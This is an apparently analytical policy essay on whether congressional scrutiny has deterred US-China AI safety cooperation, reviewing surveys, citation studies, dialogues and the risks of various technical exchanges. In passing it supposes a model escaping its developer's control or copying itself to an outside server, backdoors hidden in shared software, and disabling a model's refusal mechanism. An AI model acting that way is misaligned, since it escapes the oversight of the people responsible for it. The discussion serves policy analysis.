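These percentages are probably too high. There is no national list of Chinese-origin academics to sample at random, so the Asian American Scholar Forum, which Chen's supporters founded after his arrest, sent the survey through its members and 11 professional and alumni associations. People who felt targeted had more reason to reply, and recipients knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both problems would exaggerate the fear. They are reassured by two similar surveys with similar results, but those may have had the same problems. Still,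 only an enormous bias would make the finding unimportant. If the true share worried about collaborating with China were half what they found, it would still be about a third.

The figure on grants does not show that scientists are avoiding contact, because a frightened scientist may give up federal money in order to keep working with a colleague in Beijing. Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion.

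This pattern probably holds for computer scientists too. Faculty in engineering and computer science were more likely than other faculty to consider avoiding grants, and the difference disappeared once Xie and colleagues accounted for how afraid people were.

Using publication records, Xie and colleagues counted 196 Chinese-origin engineers and computer scientists who moved from American to Chinese institutions in 2018, and 298 in 2021. The China Initiative can explain only part of this rise of about 50%, because the number had been growing since the early 2000s as China spent more on research.

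### What the NIH investigations did

People often carry on despite the worries they report in surveys. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines scientists' publications instead. In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned China.

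Jia and colleagues compared two groups of life scientists in the United States. The first was 35,140 people who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 people who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. The basic calculation is:

Effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

T is the logarithm of average yearly citations for the scientists with Chinese ties, and C is the same for the comparison group. Period 1 is 2015 to 2018 and period 2 is 2019 to 2021. Citations fell in both groups because newer papers have had less time to be cited. T fell by 0.96 and C by 0.87, a difference of 0.09, or about 9%. The method assumes that T and C would have changed by the same amount without the investigations.

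Jia and colleagues estimated that citations fell by about 10%, after adjusting for differences between the groups such as each scientist's past productivity. The number of biomedical papers fell by only about 2%. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers had become worse or other scientists had become less willing to cite them.

The main difficulty is the pandemic, which covers two of the three later years and disrupted travel to China. Jia and colleagues answer this fairly well. The gap began to close in 2019, before the pandemic, and losses were larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, which the pandemic would not obviously explain. Losses were also larger in fields with more US-China collaboration, but closed borders could just as easily have caused that.

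Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than those elsewhere. One would expect this if 214 cases had frightened tens of thousands of people, but a shock such as the pandemic would also have affected every university.

The most direct evidence of a chilling effect comes from interviews with 12 scientists, most of them senior and in the life sciences. Nearly all were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of those two had almost closed their laboratory. Others could have continued legally but feared that a paperwork error would lead to an investigation, and they repeatedly had to ask university administrators about changing rules. The few who felt little effect were not of Chinese heritage.

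The NIH has partly accepted the criticism. Monica Bertagnolli, who became its director in 2023, acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a column in a medical journal.

All this makes it likely that American scientists will avoid Chinese colleagues when the agency that funds them starts investigating such ties. The implications for AI safety are less clear. CAISI's staff do not depend on grants, and private foundations pay for much of the unofficial dialogue with China. The Select Committee can embarrass a researcher and press an agency to act, but it cannot itself suspend anyone's funding. Applying these results to AI safety therefore means assuming that a letter from Congress frightens people roughly as much as an inquiry by their funder.

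### Joint papers in AI

Joint papers give little sign that fear of scrutiny has driven AI researchers apart. Japanese government analysts found that joint US-China papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, the first drop in 28 years, while international papers overall rose by 7%. AI was an exception to the drop, according to ETO, a research group at Georgetown University. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) reported that joint AI papers had quintupled since 2010 to 9,660 a year, more than for any other pair of countries.

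Joint AI research thus seems to have held up while the China Initiative was running, which is evidence against a large chilling effect in the field but doesn't rule out a smaller one. AI research was growing quickly everywhere, so the number of joint papers could have risen even as their share of American work fell. These counts also end before the House created the Select Committee in January 2023, so they provide no evidence about the committee's effect.

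More recent figures cover collaborations with Chinese military-affiliated institutes, which lawmakers most want to end. Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, counted more than 3,500 papers that American institutions wrote with these institutes in 2019, and nearly 2,500 in 2024, according to AP's *China and the US have long collaborated in ‘open research’*. That is a fall of about 30%, but the count covers fields from geology to medicine and does not separate out AI.

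The fall is hard to attribute to the Select Committee, since the peak came more than three years before the committee existed. New federal restrictions and the pandemic both followed the peak. Supporters of scrutiny could fairly call the fall progress, because these are military-affiliated partners. They might also worry that nearly 2,500 papers a year still appear, and that more than 500 American universities and institutes have taken part in such work in recent years.

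Papers are a poor measure of the contact that matters most for AI safety. For example, if CAISI compared its tests with those of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, it might never publish the results.

### What people in AI safety report

No current or former official of CAISI or its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, appears to have said publicly that fear of Congress stopped them from meeting a Chinese counterpart. This is weak evidence either way, because an official who feared attention would be unlikely to say so publicly.

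Outsiders agree that there has been little contact. Asia Society wrote in mid-2026 that American officials, including CAISI's, "have not engaged seriously" with China's AI safety specialists, even at international meetings that both attended, such as the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. But it mostly blamed bureaucracy and did not mention fear of Congress. There is also no way to compare CAISI's behaviour before and after the House created the Select Committee, because the government announced the institute ten months later, at the Bletchley summit.

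Singer and colleagues come closest to blaming Congress. They inferred "minimal U.S. appetite" for engagement with CnAISDA partly from proposed bills to restrict AI research with China. But they gave equal weight to officials' worry that technical cooperation would improve Chinese capabilities. They cited no one who had declined a meeting because of a bill.

*China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, passes on a warning from Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET that spending a lot of time in China, or staying in close contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get an American security clearance. The organisation had also heard that a background in China, "possibly even just visiting", could rule someone out of some Western government jobs. It isn't sure how large the effect is, and notes that the Boren Awards, an American programme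 for future federal employees, give preference to applicants who want to study in countries such as China.

A student who hopes to work at CAISI might reasonably turn down a fellowship in Beijing after reading this, and no survey of officials would include that decision. But security officials decide on clearances, and they would worry about foreign contacts even if the Select Committee didn't exist.

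By contrast, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in some Track II dialogues, reported in May 2026 that exchanges between think tanks, experts and companies had stayed fairly active while official talks stalled. Some of the Americans made concrete proposals, such as cooperating on biosecurity tests and on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The article does not mention Americans who were afraid to take part, but its author would not have seen anyone there who was too afraid to attend.

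China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) goes further, arguing that research contact on AI governance "intensified" after Trump returned to office. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have held 12 rounds of a dialogue on AI since October 2019, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They updated a joint glossary of AI terms in January 2026. Leading scientists from both countries have met five times since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, compared the two countries' rules with scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai.

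This student prize essay lists examples instead of counting all contact, so it can't establish that contact grew. Its examples do show that scrutiny hasn't stopped all contact, and they suggest that contact survives mainly where private foundations pay for it. Fear of Congress could explain this pattern, because Congress has far more power over an agency than over a foundation, but so could officials simply following White House policy. The funders seem to have said little in public about whether congressional attention affects what they support.

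The best-documented case of excessive legal caution in AI involved sanctions rather than Congress. NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, published a handbook on 23 March 2026 that tied submissions to American sanctions law, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a government search tool that covered many more organisations than the conference had to exclude. Two days later, the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to the conference or providing services to it. The organisers then narrowed the rule to a much shorter sanctions list. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a "miscommunication" with its legal team and apologised.

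The organisers corrected this mistake within a week because thousands of people could see it. If a university's lawyers misread the same list in a private email about one professor's workshop, the professor would probably stay at home.

### Other explanations

The Trump administration's attitude explains much of what happened in 2025. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, and the director of the AI Safety Institute resigned soon afterwards. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States had promised $11 million to an international network of safety institutes, including $3.8 million through the foreign aid agency that the administration was dismantling. Even without a letter from Congress, staff at the institute could conclude that a trip to meet CnAISDA would be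 unwelcome.

In 2026 the White House changed its mind while the Select Committee stayed much the same. By late April the Treasury was saying AI would be on the agenda of the Beijing summit. Geopolitechs suggests that Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed Washington, was one important reason for the change. Congressional scrutiny evidently did not prevent the September talks once the president wanted them. It may still have affected who took part, since there is no public sign that CAISI did.

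The White House's lack of interest explains what happened in 2024 less well. The Biden administration held the Geneva meeting that May, but did not invite China when it gathered the world's AI safety institutes in San Francisco a few months later. One practical reason may be that CnAISDA did not yet exist, so it wasn't obvious whom to invite.

Asia Society considers this confusion a major obstacle in both capitals. In Washington, CAISI knows how to test models but has no authority over their release. The National Security Agency has more authority and wants a larger role. The Treasury leads the talks, but with a small staff that has little background in AI. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, but has no settled role in the dialogue. In Beijing, one agency regulates online content, another handles industrial policy,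 and the foreign ministry conducts talks but lacks the technical staff to assess a model. An American who wanted to compare tests for chemical weapons risks would struggle to find one Chinese office with both the knowledge and the permission to do it.

Divided responsibility is a good explanation for slow negotiations but a weaker one for the lack of informal contact, because two scientists at the same summit can discuss published test methods without waiting for their governments to reorganise. It may also make officials more fearful. When an agency's responsibility for the subject is disputed, its officials have more difficulty defending a meeting as part of the job and are easier to accuse of exceeding their role, as happened to the White House science office in 2011.

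Some Americans avoid these talks because they think the talks are a bad idea. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a camp in Washington that expects Beijing to concede very little and to draw out negotiations to delay change. It adds that some policymakers see China itself as the top AI safety risk. An official who declines an invitation for these reasons would decline it even without the scrutiny. A less hawkish official might accept a limited meeting. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that experts can build relationships now without sharing new technical information. From outside, it would be hard to tell whether an official who kept to that limit was following sensible advice or afraid of Congress.

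Visas and travel limits probably matter less. They can make it hard for a Chinese scientist to attend a meeting in California, but Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined Sanders's panel by video. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have met in England, Italy and China, but never in the United States. This year's NeurIPS has its main site in Sydney. Travel problems might affect where people meet, but they don't explain why CAISI has not engaged seriously with Chinese specialists at meetings both attended.

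Beijing has become cautious too. In July 2026 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the commission's first official trip to China since 2019. They met Chinese officials, think tanks and business representatives, but some of China's leading technology companies would not see them. Mike Kuiken, the vice-chair, called this "itself a data point" in the commission's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026). *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reported that analysts saw the refusals as part of Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy.

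That may be right, but the companies had their own reason. The commission was gathering material for its annual report, and it arrived as the United States was accusing Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models. A Chinese executive could well have concluded that anything said in the meeting would end up in a proposal for new restrictions. If so, the scrutiny did discourage contact, but only on the Chinese side.

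Chinese specialists also worry about what Congress might do later. According to Geopolitechs, some doubt that any agreement would survive a change of politics in Washington, and others fear that joint tests would let American intelligence collect information about Chinese companies. Chinese academics face pressure at home as well. Baptista reported that during the NeurIPS dispute, shortly before the organisers backed down, the China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop taking applications for funding to attend the conference. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), a Chinese scientist who had previously helped run the conference's paper selection said that many colleagues would not submit papers because doing so might seem "politically incorrect" and damage their careers.

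China's caution has limits, though, and its institutions are evidently willing to do some technical work with foreign governments. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it "remarkable" that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations, as Singer and colleagues noted. Unlike Singapore, the United States has the Select Committee, but it is also China's main rival and has put the Beijing academy on its export blacklist.

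### Telling the causes apart

These explanations lead to different predictions, and some of the records needed to check them should already exist.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of Congress | Contact falls more at universities that receive a committee letter than at similar ones that don't | Joint AI papers and events before and after each letter |
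| White House policy | Contact changes when the president's position does, even if Congress stays the same | The Commerce Department's quarterly reports to Congress on staff travel to China |
| Divided responsibility | Invitations go unanswered or pass from one agency to another | CAISI's correspondence |
| Belief that contact is harmful | Officials decline even confidential meetings, and give security reasons | Confidential interviews with former staff |
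| Visas and travel limits | Meetings in the United States suffer, while online meetings and those in third countries continue | Attendance lists |
| Chinese caution | Chinese institutions turn down British and Singaporean invitations too | Records of the British and Singaporean institutes |

The travel reports would be the easiest place to start, although they would miss meetings outside China. A better study would use the method of Jia and colleagues to compare AI safety researchers on federal grants with those on private money, including only researchers who had Chinese co-authors before 2023. If the federally funded group lost more of its Chinese contacts after the Select Committee began its university investigations, while both groups kept their contacts in other countries, the most likely reason would be fear of losing grants. New grant rules, especially the National Science Foundation's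 July 2026 restrictions, would complicate the comparison, so the study would have to stop before they took effect or exclude partners on the restricted lists.

The change of control in the House in January 2027 offers another test, because Trump will still be president and Beijing's policy may not change much. If Democrats turn the Select Committee's attention from universities to chip sales, and CAISI's scientists then start meeting their Chinese counterparts without new instructions from the White House, that would be the best evidence so far that Congress had been deterring them.

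## Does AI safety work with Chinese bodies carry the risks that Congress fears?

Some of it does, depending mostly on what the two sides exchange. Sharing a detailed test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon could teach a Chinese laboratory things that the United States would rather keep secret. A warning that a model has escaped its developer's control would reveal much less.

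### The case for scrutiny

Many safety methods also make AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions well, which is useful to a military. Guest and Williams (2024) concluded in *Topics for track IIs* that many technical safety insights would probably spread at least some capability to a rival. RAND adds that safety help could lead China to use slightly safer but still unreliable AI in its military, where it might start a crisis.

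RAND accepts that China's researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter a great deal if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

Specialists can also reveal information without describing any method. Guest and Williams point out that if an American mentions that a company has started testing for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may infer that the company's unreleased models are close to having it.

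Chinese institutes can't credibly promise not to tell the state what they learn. ISDP (2026), in a study of American research with Chinese defence laboratories, warned that military-civil fusion blurs the line between those laboratories and others. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, has government backing and mainly aims to support the Chinese AI industry, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. Fox News reported that two other state-backed laboratories, both with ties to the defence conglomerate CETC, had written about 3,000 papers with Western researchers since 2020.

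Americans should therefore assume that anything they tell a Chinese institute may reach the Chinese government or army. That is a good reason to withhold some information, but other messages, such as a warning about a model that is out of control, are meant to reach the government.

Meetings can also give status to bodies that have little influence at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described CnAISDA as a group of leading experts that faced obstacles to turning its ambition into influence. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* noted that when CnAISDA launched, outsiders could not tell who would lead it or how it would operate. If American officials treat CnAISDA as CAISI's equal, Beijing gets credit for taking safety seriously without having to change any rules.

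China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. An American who wants to influence Chinese companies might do better to work with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, another CnAISDA member, because it has a leading role in an alliance of Chinese AI companies.

### "Chips for safety"

Many sceptics expect Beijing to ask for something in return. In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would loosen its controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. Guest and Williams noted a related complaint among American policymakers, that Washington sometimes has to make concessions just to secure a dialogue.

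*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the fullest case for suspicion. McGuire, who led AI and China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues there that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. The main evidence is that Chinese diplomats used the Geneva meeting to complain about chip controls. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

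McGuire still supports talks, as long as they cover only safety and Washington tightens its chip controls at the same time. McGuire argues that China will accept limits on its own AI only when it fears American AI enough to want limits on that too. McGuire thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24 months, but gives no calculation.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure may not work as McGuire hopes. Graylin (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of Shanghai's main AI conference, found that Chinese laboratories still want more high-end chips but have reorganised their work around the shortage. This takes up engineering time, but it doesn't suggest that they are desperate enough to accept limits they dislike. Graylin also found that export controls and blacklistings had become China's main grievance, so Chinese officials will probably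 keep raising them.

Other experts disagree about whether to loosen chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by the news site Domino Theory, would consider it because the controls have not stopped China from building powerful AI. Anthropic wants tighter controls, arguing that a closer race would push companies in both countries to release models before making them safe. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group replied that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes makes technical dialogue harder. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) supports talks but rejects any trade of chips for safety.

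Singer is probably right about the trade, because China could count the chips it received, while the United States would have no reliable way to check whether China had kept its side of the bargain. This is a reason to keep chips out of the negotiations, but not to avoid workshops, where a CAISI scientist comparing testing methods with a colleague from Shanghai cannot offer chips. The danger is greater in the official dialogue, because the Treasury conducts it alongside trade talks, where both sides expect to exchange concessions, though the American side did keep chip controls out in September.

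### The case for contact

Americans are exposed to accidents and misuse involving Chinese models whether or not anyone in Washington talks to China, and Congress can't make Chinese developers test their models properly before publishing them.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to two conditions: both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental detonation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI safety methods often meet the first condition but not the second, because explaining how to train a model to refuse requests, for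 example, also means explaining a good deal about how to train a model.

Contact would also help the United States learn what China is doing. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, said talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu also wanted to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese officials have the same motive for attending, and will presumably say less if Americans describe the talks this way. Still, talks could help the United States learn what Chinese developers test before release and what they decide to withhold. It can already study the models they publish, but knows much less about these decisions and tests.

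But better information might not make the race safer. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of technology races. More openness about progress makes the race more dangerous in one model, but in the other only when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

Much AI safety knowledge is not secret. Chinese researchers have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers since 2017, when they overtook the British, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to Anthropic's. This suggests that the Chinese side already has some expertise in such testing, but it doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

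Unofficial talks have also lasted without much goodwill. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) says its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua has survived because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust". It describes such talks as useful for exploring issues before governments have settled their positions.

### Six kinds of exchange

Bucknall and colleagues asked how cooperation on safety research could harm a country that takes part. They identified four risks:

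- The work could help everyone build more capable AI, including dangerous AI.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country itself.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in the power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They judged that research on verification and agreement on common protocols were safer than shared infrastructure or joint work on evaluations. They did not try to measure the benefits, so their ranking shows where cooperation is least dangerous, not where it is most worthwhile. Applied to the exchanges that Americans and Chinese might plausibly attempt, the four risks suggest roughly this division:

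| Exchange | Risk | Reasonable to share | Better to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Low | What happened, which systems are in danger, whom to call | How the model works |
| General testing methods | Low to moderate | How to organise red teams and keep test questions out of training data | Prompting techniques that improve performance |
| Tests for biological or cyber misuse | High | Broad categories of danger, overall results | Questions, model answers and expert knowledge |
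| Securing model weights | Moderate for standards, high for details | General standards | A company's actual defences |
| Interpretability research | Low if published | Published methods | Findings about unreleased models |
| Verification of agreements | Low for research, higher for inspections | Tools that both sides develop in the open | Chip designs and data centre security |

An incident alert can be short. An American official might tell Beijing that a model has broken into outside computers, which computers are in danger and how to recognise the attack. Chinese officials would learn that the model exists and what it can do, and could try to exploit the confusion. In return, the United States would expect the same warning about a Chinese model, which could keep American officials from mistaking an accident for an attack.

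The bigger problem with alerts is that nobody may answer. ChinaTalk recalled that during the 2023 balloon incident, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese armed forces did not connect the call. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a shared definition of an incident and rules on who receives what information. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, want the two governments to get used to talking before an emergency. Regular practice calls between named specialists would be an easy way to start.

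Experts disagree about the risk of cooperating on general testing methods. Singer puts testing first on the agenda, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call it a key exchange, but Bucknall and colleagues place evaluations among the harder areas. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Bucknall and colleagues, though the other two proposals, which came later, are a partial reply. Cooperation on testing would give the United States a better idea of what it means when a Chinese developer reports that a model has passed a safety test.

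Much of the disagreement concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Without it, testers may miss a dangerous ability, but the same techniques also improve the model's other abilities. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. Singer would not let either side explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data. This restriction would remove much of the risk but also some of the value, because a tester who is bad at elicitation may judge a dangerous model safe.

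Guest and Williams would divide the subject differently, sharing tests of whether a model can evade its developer, such as by copying itself to an outside server, but not tests of its knowledge of weapons. China could hardly use a model against the United States if the model had escaped China's control. But they concede that the tests they would share may also help people build better AI agents. That drawback is more serious now that developers compete to sell agents.

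Tests for biological or cyber misuse carry the most risk. A detailed biological test is partly a list of what an attacker needs to know. Chinese specialists who saw it would learn which steps American experts consider hardest, and a weapons laboratory could use the scores to track its own progress. Guest and Williams add that a rival that can't measure its offensive abilities will find it harder to plan how to use them.

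These tests could also bring the United States the largest benefit, because one badly guarded open-weight model could help terrorists anywhere. ChinaTalk published a survey in which 13 specialists rated 12 topics for talks. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats and biosecurity controls on models had among the highest combined scores for feasibility and value. The seven former American officials were more pessimistic than the six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety, and gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The author found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so the survey is only a rough guide.

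American and Chinese organizations could reduce the risk by exchanging test results instead of test questions. A Chinese developer could run an American test in a sealed computing environment that outputs only a score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early evidence that such environments can keep test data private. But the developer would have to put an unreleased model into a system its rival had helped design, and might refuse for the same reasons an American company would.

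Advising Chinese developers on how to secure model weights is awkward because China is one of the main countries the United States wants to protect weights from. Guest and Williams warn that detailed knowledge of a company's defences could help someone get around them. Bucknall and colleagues see more room for cooperation on general standards, since countries already agree on cryptographic standards while keeping their own systems confidential. The United States also gains less than it might seem from giving security advice, because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The advice would become more valuable if China began to withhold its most dangerous models.

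Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, for instance to detect hidden behaviour. Chinese researchers can already read most of the published methods. The work does carry risks. Guest and Williams note that it seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts. Anyone who can find the part of a model that makes it refuse requests may also be able to disable it. But collaboration would mean more people looking for hidden behaviour, including in the Chinese models that American companies use.

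Guest and Williams recommend other technical topics as safer, including how to detect unusual behaviour and how to stop AI systems from seeking power. They also suggest studying accidents that happen when many AI systems interact, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010. That seems an especially good subject because American and Chinese AI agents will interact on the same networks, and neither country can control both sets of agents.

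Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, without relying on the company's word. Joint work on this could expose chip designs or the security of data centres. A dishonest partner might also build in a backdoor that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing that danger by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. The tools would give the United States a way to enforce a future agreement.

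The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk with China but sign no agreements. It notes that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. It also argues that AI has no equivalent of battleship tonnage, which navies could count under the 1922 naval treaty. McGuire likewise thinks any AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify.

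These are good reasons not to sign a treaty now, but they make research on verification more useful, because the United States could not safely sign a treaty without it. American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to monitor nuclear tests during the Cold War, which helped later arms control. Computing power may be the nearest thing AI has to tonnage, but the methods for measuring its use are still immature, and a model's abilities don't depend on computing power alone.

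### Safeguards and their weaknesses

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a narrow agenda that leaves out export controls, policy on open-source models and Chinese access to American models, an issue that has already come up because Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. They also want the exchange to be "parallel", with each side sharing its practices without making its own safety measures depend on the other's. These limits answer much of the "chips for safety" objection. The proposal's main weakness is that Washington can't stop China from bringing up chips or leaving the talks over an unrelated dispute. China suspended several dialogues in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

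Beijing's aims are also unclear. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua, says Beijing wants substantive technical engagement but concedes that the government has not published a clear agenda.

Delegations with technical experts might avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks. Asia Society thinks generalists ran that channel on both sides, while McGuire, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander say that the Americans brought experts and the Chinese did not. Either way, the United States can choose only its own delegation, and its best experts know the most secrets. Singer recommends that officials work closely with AI companies to avoid revealing sensitive information. That would help, although a company might call something secret only because it was embarrassing.

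Advance notice to Congress would make it harder to accuse officials of secretly meeting Chinese counterparts. The Wolf Amendment already requires 30 days' notice for some meetings. Under a lighter version, officials could give the chairs and ranking members of the relevant committees a confidential agenda. But a member who opposed the meeting could leak the agenda and deter people from attending. For emergency calls, officials would need permission to notify Congress afterwards instead.

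A written exemption for safety research would reassure university lawyers, but Congress would have to define safety. Under a broad definition, a researcher could share training methods that mostly make models more useful. Chinese rules also require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", as Guest and Williams note, so a filter that blocks harmful requests could be used for censorship. Congress could avoid some of these problems by exempting specific activities, such as warning a developer about a dangerous flaw or comparing published tests.

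An exemption in a new law might not help with institutions already on the Entity List, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy called its listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington reverse it, Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*. *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (The Wire China, 2025) expected the listing to make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. The Commerce Department could license a particular safety exchange without removing the academy from the list.

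Meetings in third countries such as Singapore avoid some visa problems, and neither side has to deal with the politics of visiting a rival's capital. They do nothing to protect secrets, because people can say too much anywhere and American export rules still apply abroad. They could also look like an attempt to avoid the travel reports that Congress requires, but CAISI could address that suspicion by reporting the meetings voluntarily.
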